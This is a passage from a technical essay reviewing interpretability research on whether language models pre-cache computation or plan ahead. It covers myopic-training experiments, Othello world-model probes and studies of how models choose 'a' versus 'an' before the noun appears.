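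The myopia gap is the extra loss that comes from this restriction:

myopia gap = lowest total loss of a myopic model − lowest total loss of any model

The gap measures how much pre-caching helps with the task. If it is small, a model can do about as well with breadcrumbs alone.

The local myopia bonus concerns one particular model with parameters φ. It is the improvement in next-token prediction that would be possible if the current position stopped preparing for later ones but could still read the hidden states that φ had prepared:

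local myopia bonus = maximum over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(φ, …, φ) − ℓᵢ(φ, …, φ, θ)]

It therefore measures the sacrifice that janus predicted. The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose feature A would lower the loss on the next token by 0.1, and feature B would lower the loss on a later token by 0.5:

| Situation | Local myopia bonus | Myopia gap |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state has room for only one of them | 0.1 | 0.4 |
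| It has room for both | 0 | 0.5 |
| A alone brings both benefits | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, ordinary training favors B and myopic training favors A, so the myopic model gains 0.1 on the current token and loses 0.5 on later ones. In the second, ordinary training leads the model to learn both, but myopic training gives it no incentive to learn B. The third case is breadcrumbs. A bonus of zero therefore shows that preparing for later tokens doesn't worsen the current prediction, which could be because the preparation doesn't interfere with it or because the model isn't preparing at all.

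The gap can also be small when next-token loss rises a lot. If B reduced the loss by only 0.11 and there was room for one feature, the gap would be 0.01, even though next-token loss would be 0.1 higher. It therefore helps to measure both the gap and the increase in next-token loss.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training produces a myopic model under certain conditions. One is that the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A real transformer's loss is not strongly convex, so any measured gap is an estimate. Myopic training also leaves some features that only help later, because all positions share parameters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that a feature the model learns because it helps predict the next token at one position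 will also appear at other positions.

### A task that needs ten earlier sines

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task that rewards it heavily. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch, which is on with probability p. The target is

- xₙ, if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on

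The sine of the current number is never useful at its own position, but it may be useful at any of the next ten. A two-layer model can compute each sine in the first layer, at the position where the number arrives, and use attention in the second layer to add up ten of them. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once, which is the same problem as with the ten cubes discussed earlier.

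Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on this task, with ordinary and with myopic training. The table gives their losses divided by p, since only a fraction p of the targets are sums:

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The myopic model did no better than this when every target was a sum, and only slightly better in the other cases. The ordinary models learned the task well, even at p = 0.01. At that value, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine, so the model was learning to compute sines that it usually wouldn't use.

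In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it could read the earlier ones too, and their sum lay along a single direction. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because sin(10x) has almost no linear correlation with x. In the myopic model, the pattern of correlations suggested a crude computation of everything only when it was needed.

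This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but the first layer stores information used to compute later answers, not the answers themselves. A model could pre-cache a lot this way without representing any later token in its hidden states.

Multiplication gave a similar result with a larger network. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. They reversed the digits and padded each number with zeros, so that 73 might become 3 7 0 0. Ordinary and myopic training both worked when the first number had up to three digits, and both failed when each number had eight. Between those sizes, ordinary training was sometimes far more accurate. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

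In another experiment with numbers of up to five digits, Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros to either five or ten digits. Padding to ten digits instead of five raised the ordinary model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers to 99%, but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. A padding zero is easy to predict, so the ordinary model can use that position to work on the multiplication. The myopic model isn't trained to do this, and the longer input probably makes it harder to attend to the relevant digits.

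### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they trained another network that read earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so that training could optimize it only for predicting the next token. As a baseline, they trained a network that couldn't read earlier positions at all.

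| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the ordinary model typically gives the right token about 1.13 times the probability that the myopic model does. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by much more: 2.05 with ordinary training and 1.93 with myopic training. The myopic model therefore gets 94% of the benefit without any off-diagonal gradient. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions get from earlier ones in a model of this size.

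I think the 94% makes breadcrumbs look somewhat stronger than they are. Much of the benefit comes from seeing the earlier words, which a transformer can do without any useful computation at earlier positions, because its first attention layer reads the original token vectors. A fairer baseline would let each position read those vectors but nothing the model computed from them. The gap of 0.12 might be a much larger share of the benefit beyond that baseline.

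On text from a collection of books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of the sequence, where there are few earlier tokens to read, but it quickly fell behind. This is what one would expect if the ordinary model pre-caches, using some of its early computation for later tokens. The result therefore depends on the length of the text. With only 64 tokens, a model has few later positions to prepare for, and the gap might be larger over several thousand.

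The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little. Wu and colleagues take this as further support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The small bonus is evidence against a large sacrifice of the kind janus predicted, but it would be just as small if GPT-2 had enough capacity both to predict the next token and to prepare for later ones.

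Pre-caching can also matter a great deal in a few places while barely changing the average loss. The multiplication results show that the same architecture relies heavily on pre-caching when a task requires it, and ordinary text contains some arithmetic.

These experiments also don't directly explain the results of *Future Lens*. Wu and colleagues compared the losses of their language models, but did not test whether later tokens are harder to decode from the myopic models. If they were just as easy to decode, breadcrumbs would be enough to explain why probes succeed. Rofin and colleagues have indirect evidence for this explanation from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. A linear map that predicted later tokens relied more on features that mainly affect the next prediction than on features that mainly affect later ones.

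### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues then compared ordinary and myopic training on eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest of these models.

This is plausible because a larger model has more room for features that don't help immediately, and more layers in which later positions can build on them. But Wu and colleagues did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, which weakens the experiment. They instead started from the published Pythia checkpoints, which had already been trained in the ordinary way, and trained them further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens.

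The models had therefore already learned whatever pre-caching ordinary training teaches. Myopic training doesn't reward these features, but it doesn't remove them either, so some may have survived and made the gap too small. The gap may instead be too large, because the myopic models had to adjust to a new kind of training while the ordinary ones continued as before. The larger models may have had more to unlearn. They also went through more updates (about 156,000 for the largest model and about 20,000 for the smallest), because Wu and colleagues used smaller batches for them. It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from these differences.

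An earlier experiment, described in the post by janus, found the same trend. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, informally compared four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the training settings separately for each kind. Myopic training hurt performance very little at 117 million parameters and more in larger models. The post gives no figures, and janus warns against treating the result as strong evidence, but it is reassuring that the smallest model behaved like Wu and colleagues' GPT-2.

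Nobody seems to have published a myopia gap for a language model with more than 2.8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a much larger gap than GPT-2's, so model size can't be the only thing that affects the gap.

In the closest recent work, Monea and colleagues separated the positions that predict from those that supply information to later positions. They trained their models from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which avoids two of the problems with the Pythia experiment. They also measured gradients from losses up to 512 tokens ahead. At every distance, the positions that supplied information received relatively more of this gradient than positions in an ordinary transformer did. But they did not remove the off-diagonal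 terms from any model, so their experiment measures how much predicting and supplying information interfere with each other, not how much pre-caching helps.

Their improvement over an ordinary transformer grew with size, from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. This looks like evidence that the two jobs interfere more in larger models, but the control model, which had the extra positions without the separation, improved with size too:

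| Parameters | Gain from extra computation alone | Further gain from separating the two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The further gain hardly changes. With a second control, which had twice the memory, the difference is smaller at the smallest size and about 0.02 at the other sizes.

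The gain from separation is also close to the local myopia bonus of 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, although the two experiments used different text and methods. Wu and colleagues call the trade-off insignificant, while Monea and colleagues think avoiding it is worth redesigning the transformer, but they don't really disagree about its size. Larger models may benefit more from preparing for later tokens, but there is little sign so far that this worsens their predictions of the next one.

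## Features that do not help with the next token

The myopia gap measures how much pre-caching lowers a model's loss, but it doesn't explain why a model has a particular feature. Rofin and colleagues study features one at a time. They call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal next-token predictor doesn't compute it. For example, if a language's only texts are "a x y a" and "b x y b", the first letter is useless at "x" because "y" comes next in both texts. Predicting the last token at "y" does require the first letter.

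Trained transformers often represent such features anyway, and Rofin and colleagues trace them to particular parts of the training signal.

### Three routes to a feature

Training can shape the hidden state at "dog" in "The dog barked loudly" in three ways. In direct learning, the gradient of the loss on the next token, "barked", reaches the model's weights through this hidden state. In pre-caching, the gradient of the loss on a later token, "loudly", reaches the weights through the same hidden state. In circuit sharing, the gradient reaches the weights without passing through this hidden state. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a change that helps at "The" or "barked" also alters what the model computes at "dog". These three parts of the gradient add up exactly to the full gradient.

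Circuit sharing can spread a feature to positions where it has no use. Whether a quotation is still open matters for the next token at the end of a sentence, but hardly at all after "New" in "New York". If a model learns to track open quotations because this helps at sentence endings, the same weights will probably track them after "New" too. A feature that is useless for the next token at every position, such as the sines in Wu and colleagues' task, can't arise this way and needs pre-caching.

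### Counting tokens before the count matters

To test these ideas, Rofin and colleagues used a task called Majority. Each text starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten repeat the most frequent of those tokens, or mix the tied tokens if there was a tie. For example, if the first ten tokens contain five As, three Bs and two Cs, the rest of the text is all As. The feature of interest is the most frequent token so far. It does not help predict the next token until the tenth token, because every earlier token is followed by a random one.

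Rofin and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on this task, with and without two restrictions. One restriction, myopic training, removes pre-caching. The other, untied training, uses one set of weights for the random part of the text and another for the rest, which removes circuit sharing between the two parts. The second set can still use the hidden states produced by the first.

Probes recovered the feature from the random part less reliably when both restrictions applied than when either or both were lifted. But the models with both restrictions still predicted the first token after the random part correctly 96% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the others. The models therefore didn't need a reliable running count to get the answer, although ordinary training gave them one.

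A harder version does need pre-caching. Here the second half repeats the token that most often came right after an A. A transformer can solve this by using its first layer to mark every token that follows an A and its second layer to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so only the loss on later tokens trains the model to make the marks at those positions. Myopic models were right only 76% of the time, while the others were right at least 99% of the time.

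### Measuring each route's influence

Removing a route changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributes to a feature during ordinary training. They first train a model and fit a linear probe, which gives a direction w for the feature. Then they train the model again from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, so that the second run repeats the first. At each step they compare the current hidden state h with the one that the finished model has for the same text:

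mismatch = ½ (w · h now − w · h in the finished model)²

A route's influence is how much its part of the update reduces this mismatch. Suppose w · h is now 1 and will be 2 in the finished model. If the direct part of an update raises it by 0.02, the shared part raises it by 0.03 and the pre-cached part lowers it by 0.01, their influences are about 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01. A route's total influence is the sum of its influences over all of training.

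In Majority, the shared part had most of the influence during the random tokens until the tenth, where the feature first helps predict the next token. The model apparently learned to count because the result was useful there, and the same weights also produced a count at earlier positions.

Pre-caching may still be important when the shared influence is large, because the shared part includes every path that avoids the chosen hidden state, and some of those paths are pre-caching at other positions. If the loss on the eleventh token trains a model to compute something at the fifth, the same computation may appear at the third, where the method will count it mostly as shared. The method therefore shows how the training signal reached one position, but it doesn't show how much of the feature the model would have had without any pre-caching.

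### What Othello models know about the board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model saw only the list of squares played in each game, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

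Li and colleagues then used probes to read the board from the hidden states. A small MLP probe got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that a linear probe's accuracy depends on whether it labels discs as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. Li and colleagues also changed hidden states so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, which let them control the model's predicted moves.

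When moves are random, the board and the player to move determine the probability of every continuation. Predicting only the next move requires less information, because two different boards can allow the same moves now but different ones later.

Testing only next moves can therefore overstate how well a model represents the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They instead test whether a model allows the same longer continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and different ones after sequences that lead to different states. By this standard, models that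 did very well on next moves, including models of Othello, were far from recovering the true state of the game.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which Othello boards a model confuses. They assigned each board a random label, trained an Othello model further on 100 labelled examples, and checked which labels it gave to other boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If a model distinguishes two boards, its labels for them should often differ. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), their transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. The other four kinds of network they tested showed the same pattern.

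These models still encode a lot of information about the board. Training on next moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, judging which colour has more discs. That task depends on discs all over the board, including those that don't affect the next move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the more favourable view in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reporting that seven language models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

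Vafa and colleagues also tested their networks on a simpler problem, following an agent that moves left and right along a line of up to five positions. Transformers consistently did worse than recurrent networks and related architectures. This may be because a transformer can recompute the position from the earlier moves, whereas a recurrent network has to remember it, but Vafa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

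### Squares that do not affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues explain both the success of the probes and the confusion between boards. They trained a six-layer transformer on random Othello games and classed an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew in later layers.

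The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each route's influence. A positive number means that the route pushed the model towards the representation it ended up with:

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

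Direct learning had no clear effect on the useless squares, as the theory predicts. The model still learned them through pre-caching and circuit sharing, but the overall signal was weaker. This would explain why probes can recover most of the board, and why models tend to confuse boards that differ only in squares that don't matter yet.

Circuit sharing seems to have contributed more than pre-caching. That makes sense for Othello, because a disc that makes no difference in one position may determine whether a move is legal in another. The model needs to track the disc's square in many positions, and it uses the same weights in all of them.

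But pre-caching must matter more than its row in the table suggests. When Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model myopically, training was much less stable, the model never caught up with the ordinary one, and probes were much less accurate at reading the board from it. Some of what the table lists as circuit sharing is probably pre-caching at other positions. The myopic model may also have lacked intermediate results from earlier moves that it needed to work out the current board.

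The numbers are rough because they come from a single training run, cover only the 16 central squares and every fourth turn, and varied a lot between turns. The division into useful and useless squares is also imperfect. If a move is legal because it traps discs in two directions, changing a disc in one direction may leave the move legal, while changing one in each direction may make it illegal. The squares under those two discs can each count as useless, although a model that ignored both would make mistakes.

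### A large myopia gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues next trained ordinary and myopic language models on 64-token passages from TinyStories. The ordinary models had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, so the ordinary models typically gave the right token about 2.1 times the probability that the myopic ones did. The corresponding ratio for GPT-2 was 1.13.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The TinyStories models have only four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. A small network can compute less at the last position, so it may depend more on computation at earlier positions. The TinyStories models were also trained on only about a million passages, including repeats, compared with 4.6 million for GPT-2. If myopic models learn more slowly, more training might have closed some of the gap.

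The two papers also seem to block gradients at different points. Attention multiplies each earlier hidden state by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the hidden state, before these multiplications. The loss on "loudly" then can't change the hidden state at "dog", but it can still adjust both matrices, so the model can learn which earlier words to look for and what to copy from them. Rofin and colleagues write that they stop the gradient after computing the keys and values. The key and value matrices then receive gradients only through each position's attention to itself.

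If their code follows this description, their myopic models also received less training in how to read earlier positions, even for information as simple as which word stood there. Part of the 0.76 would then be unrelated to preparing for later tokens. This is an inference from the two papers' descriptions of their methods, since neither compares the two kinds of blocking. Rofin and colleagues present theirs as the same method that Wu and colleagues used. Training the same model both ways would show how much the difference matters.

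Despite the large gap in loss, the myopic models learned syntax about as well as the ordinary ones. Probes for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb, were about equally accurate on both kinds of model. In the ordinary models, direct learning also influenced these features far more than pre-caching did. Syntax helps predict the next word almost everywhere, so a model can learn it with little help from the losses on later tokens.

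Pre-caching had more influence on one other feature, a token's position in the original story. Rofin and colleagues had cut the passages from random places, so a model had to infer this position from the content instead of counting tokens. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, but began to do so only partway through training.

One such feature is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.76, so it is unclear what the myopic models were missing. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but they compared the models' losses, not the coherence of the models' stories.

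### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large language model to measure these influences would be very expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead measured what each feature does in the finished model. They took about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15 and found texts in which each one was especially active. They then set the feature to zero at its most active token and recorded how the model's predictions changed over the next ten or so tokens. The text itself stayed the same, so any effect on later predictions had to travel through attention. For a feature with direction w, they calculated

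Q(w) = total change in the predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token

KL divergence measures each change. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and each of the nine after it by 0.01, Q is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. Under some simplifying assumptions, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. Q can't show which route first produced the feature.

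Q varied enormously:

| What the feature responds to | Q(w) |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Poverty and marginalised communities | 0.66 |
| Colons and other punctuation | 757 |
| Software rights, permissions and licences | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes than in the middle. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text needs more pre-caching because a model has to track the text's structure. Adding high-Q features to Gemma's hidden states also made it write more code and punctuation, while adding low-Q features had no comparable effect.

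The highest values can be misleading because a tiny denominator can make a ratio huge. When the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in code, removing a feature barely changes the prediction. Rofin and colleagues excluded features that had little effect on any token, so the later effects are not negligible. But a Q of 13,711 may reflect a very predictable next token more than an unusually large effect on later ones.

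### Are pre-cached features the ones that predict later tokens?

If pre-caching explains why researchers can decode later tokens, high-Q features should be especially useful for decoding them. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's hidden states, then checked how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps relied on most. This match correlated negatively with Q at every distance, meaning that the maps relied more on features that mainly affect the next token.

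Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. They think later tokens can be decoded because predicting neighbouring tokens requires similar information, not because the model is planning. For instance, a feature for legal language helps to predict both the next word of a contract and the word three places later.

The result is good evidence about what linear maps usually pick up, but such maps may miss a lot. In the *Future Lens* experiments on GPT-J, transplanting a hidden state into a learned prompt recovered the token two places ahead about twice as often as a linear map did. The Gemma maps also make their predictions through the model's own output step, which may favour features that mainly affect the next token, since these may already be in a form the output step can use.

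Pre-cached features also don't have to identify a later token, as the sines in Wu and colleagues' task showed. A feature that records an open bracket in a program may affect many later predictions without indicating which token comes four places later. A model could therefore pre-cache a lot and still show a negative correlation, as long as most of what it pre-caches is intermediate results.

The test covers only five tokens and averages over ordinary text, so it provides little evidence about a rhyme word eight or ten tokens away, or about a few unusual features that represent particular later words. It could also misclassify some planning. A representation of "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" counts at least partly as a direct feature, because it affects the next token. Backward planning always involves such an effect, so a low Q is not evidence against it.

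## Choosing "a" or "an": when the next token depends on a later one

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Writers use "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before any other sound, so they write "an hour" but "a university". A language model has to predict the article before it has seen the word that determines it.

The right probability for "an" is a sum over the words that could follow. If an article has to come next, then

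P(an) = Σ P(w), over every word w that takes "an"

where P(w) is the probability that w is the word after the article. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" can continue only with "an accountant", with probability 0.7, or "a bookkeeper", with probability 0.3. The ideal probability for "an" is then 0.7. If a model gives it q instead, its expected loss on the article is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

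This is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.19 at q = 0.2. If a model gives "an" a probability of 0.2, its loss at that token is about 0.58 nats higher than an ideal model's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The loss at that token alone is therefore enough for next-token prediction to reward getting this probability right.

### From "financial records" straight to "an"

But a model could also estimate the 0.7 without representing "accountant", if it has learned that phrases about financial records come before "is an" more often than before "is a".

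To use this shortcut everywhere, a model would need a separate association for each kind of description. If it works out the noun first, it can reuse what it has learned about predicting nouns, and only has to learn which article each noun takes. That makes it plausible that models work out the noun first, but we have to look inside a model to find out whether it does.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, forward planning and backward planning. A representation of "accountant" at the end of "Someone who handles financial records is" must cause the model to write "accountant" later (forward planning) and "an" first (backward planning). "Austin" in their Texas example could meet only the first condition, because "is" fits any capital, whereas "an" fits "accountant" but not "bookkeeper". The "accountant" example is about the shortest plan the definition allows, since the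 planned word comes immediately after the next token.

### Qwen-3 and the missing "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects. The expected noun took "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as one ending in "is a therapist", because otherwise the models often didn't continue with an article. Recall is the share of the cases needing an article in which the model's top prediction was that article:

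| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | above 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 and 8 billion | above 0.8 | in between, rising with size |
| 14 billion | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |

The two smallest models always predicted "a", which is enough to be right 77% of the time on this dataset.

Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to trace which features led to each prediction. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at "is". These features strengthened others that make the model output "accountant", which in turn strengthened features that make it output "an". Even models that did badly had some features for the planned noun.

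Hanna and Ameisen automatically classified a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either made the expected noun more likely or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. To test whether these features mattered, they set them to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

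Removing the features made "an" less likely when it was the right answer, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change did much when the right answer was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs evidence about the noun only to choose "an". Removing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm too, but amplifying random features didn't help.

The shortcut can't easily explain this, because changing the features for "accountant" shouldn't affect the article if the model went straight from "financial records" to "an". But amplifying those features could also raise the probability of "an" without further computation, if the direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the direction that makes the model output "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effects were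 much weaker, and amplification now did harm about as often as it helped. So the planning features mostly influence the article through other features, which is consistent with the traced circuit.

I think the remaining weakness is in what counts as a planning feature. A feature that is active on texts about accountants may represent the topic of accounting rather than the word "accountant", and that topic also includes the word "bookkeeper", which takes "a". A feature that makes the model output "acc" is much more specific, but the selection rule accepts both. A stricter test would use descriptions that fit two nouns with different articles and change only which noun the model is more likely to produce.

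Steering in ordinary stories gives another reason for caution. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified planning features from the article task while models continued children's stories, the models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. The result also suggests that a planned noun influences the article only in contexts where the model is already likely to produce one.

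### One dog, an octopus and four horses

A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word spread over two tokens, in which case it would be spelling the word, not planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with a second task, in which the model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", which is hard to see as a single word.

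This task also makes the shortcut less plausible, because no phrase in the prompt goes with "is" in particular and the model has to subtract. The model might only work out that the answer is singular, without representing the number, but Hanna and Ameisen found features for "1" that fed into features for saying "is".

All the models predicted "are" correctly when it was the right word. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to predict "is" when it was right, while models with 8 billion or more predicted it every time. Removing and amplifying the planning features again had the expected effects on "is" and little effect on "are".

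The small models could do the subtraction once the verb was there, but they failed to use the number when choosing the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number almost every time, producing text like "there are 1 dog". The larger models did much worse with the wrong verb and, after "is", tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

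In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender. One prompt describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the model should continue with "el pulpo", the octopus. Recall of "el" was fairly high across 411 descriptions, but recall of "la" never rose above 0.6, even in the largest models. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. Those few responded to the English word, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

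Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread". The choice depends on the noun, so horses, cows and birds each take a different one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with Qwen-3, which handles Chinese well, by replacing the planning features for one noun with those for another. The smallest model switched to the other noun's measure word in 20% of cases, and the highest rate at any size was 52%. With other features held fixed, the effect was about half as large. The test used only ten sentences, so the percentages are rough.

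These models had all been trained further as assistants. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which are better evidence of what next-token prediction achieves on its own. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better than the assistants at predicting "an". But none of them achieved high recall of "is", although they too could work out the number. So ordinary pre-training was enough for the article task, while the verb task seems to have needed the later training, perhaps because that includes a lot of mathematics.

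### Steering from an elephant to a whale

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of planning in smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on questions that suggest a particular noun. The nouns came in pairs that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". For each pair, they steered the model from one noun to the other by adding, only at the question mark, 1.5 times the difference between the average hidden states for the two.

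Steering from "elephant" to "whale" made the models more likely to answer "whale" and to write "a" before it. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues also used questions that suit both nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Steering worked on these questions too, more strongly in models with assistant training. This comes close to the stricter test, because their wording doesn't favour either article.

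This doesn't contradict the finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Using steering to change how often a model chooses "an" is easier than getting the correct article as its top prediction without steering. Maar and colleagues also used easy questions, keeping only those that at least two of three fairly small models answered correctly, and began every prompt with two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an".

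Their method is also less specific. The average difference between elephant questions and whale questions includes everything that distinguishes them at the question mark. It may include a prediction of "an" that the model made without using the noun. Adding the difference would then change both the noun and the article, but the noun wouldn't determine the article. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on individual features are better evidence on this point, although they cover only one family of models.

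### The sound of a word that has not appeared

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) start instead with the property of the noun that decides the article. Allomorphs are different forms of the same grammatical element, such as "a" and "an". Kim and Lee studied three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

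They first looked at the vectors that represent each token before the models' first layer. They trained a linear classifier on these vectors to separate words that take "an" from words that take "a", using only about 9,000 tokens whose spelling gives the right answer. Then they tested it on exceptions such as "hour", "honor" and "university". It classified all 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. After they removed the classifier's direction from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance, so the distinction seems to lie along a single direction.

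To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee made up 500 words, each a random vector that resembled those of real words, and varied their component along the direction. They put each word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a/an [word]", asked for an English translation, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". Chinese doesn't have this choice of article, so the sentence gives no clue. As they moved the component from its typical value for "a" words to that for "an" words, all three models switched from strongly preferring "a" to less strongly preferring "an".

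No model had seen these words in training, so none could have memorised which article goes with them or with a context that predicts them. The article must have depended on a property of the word after it. However, that word was already in the Chinese sentence, so the model only had to carry it over, which is easier than working out "accountant" from a description.

For ordinary text, Kim and Lee used a version of *Future Lens*, in which a linear map takes the hidden state that predicts the article and estimates the final-layer state that predicts the word after it. With hidden states from late layers, the map's top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time. The figure was much lower at randomly chosen positions.

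Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages where the model's top predictions for both the article and the following word were correct, and five guesses are easier than one, so the 90% doesn't mean that models can usually predict the word after next. The comparison with random positions may also exaggerate how much the choice of article matters. An article gives little information about the word after it, so the model predicts that word mainly from earlier text, which is already available before the article. At a random position, the following word may depend much more on the token in between. I would have liked a comparison with "the", which also comes before nouns but is always written the same way. If the following word were just as easy to decode before "the", the need to choose between "a" and "an" couldn't be the reason it is easy to decode.

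### Do the interventions agree?

Kim and Lee then used the linear map in reverse to find which direction in the hidden state before the article corresponds to the sound of the following word. In 1,000 cases where the model was going to write "a" and 1,000 where it was going to write "an", they set the component along this direction to its average value for the other article. At the best layers, the top prediction switched in 84–90% of cases.

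They repeated both experiments on a much larger Llama model and on models for two languages in which the form of the article also depends on how the next word begins:
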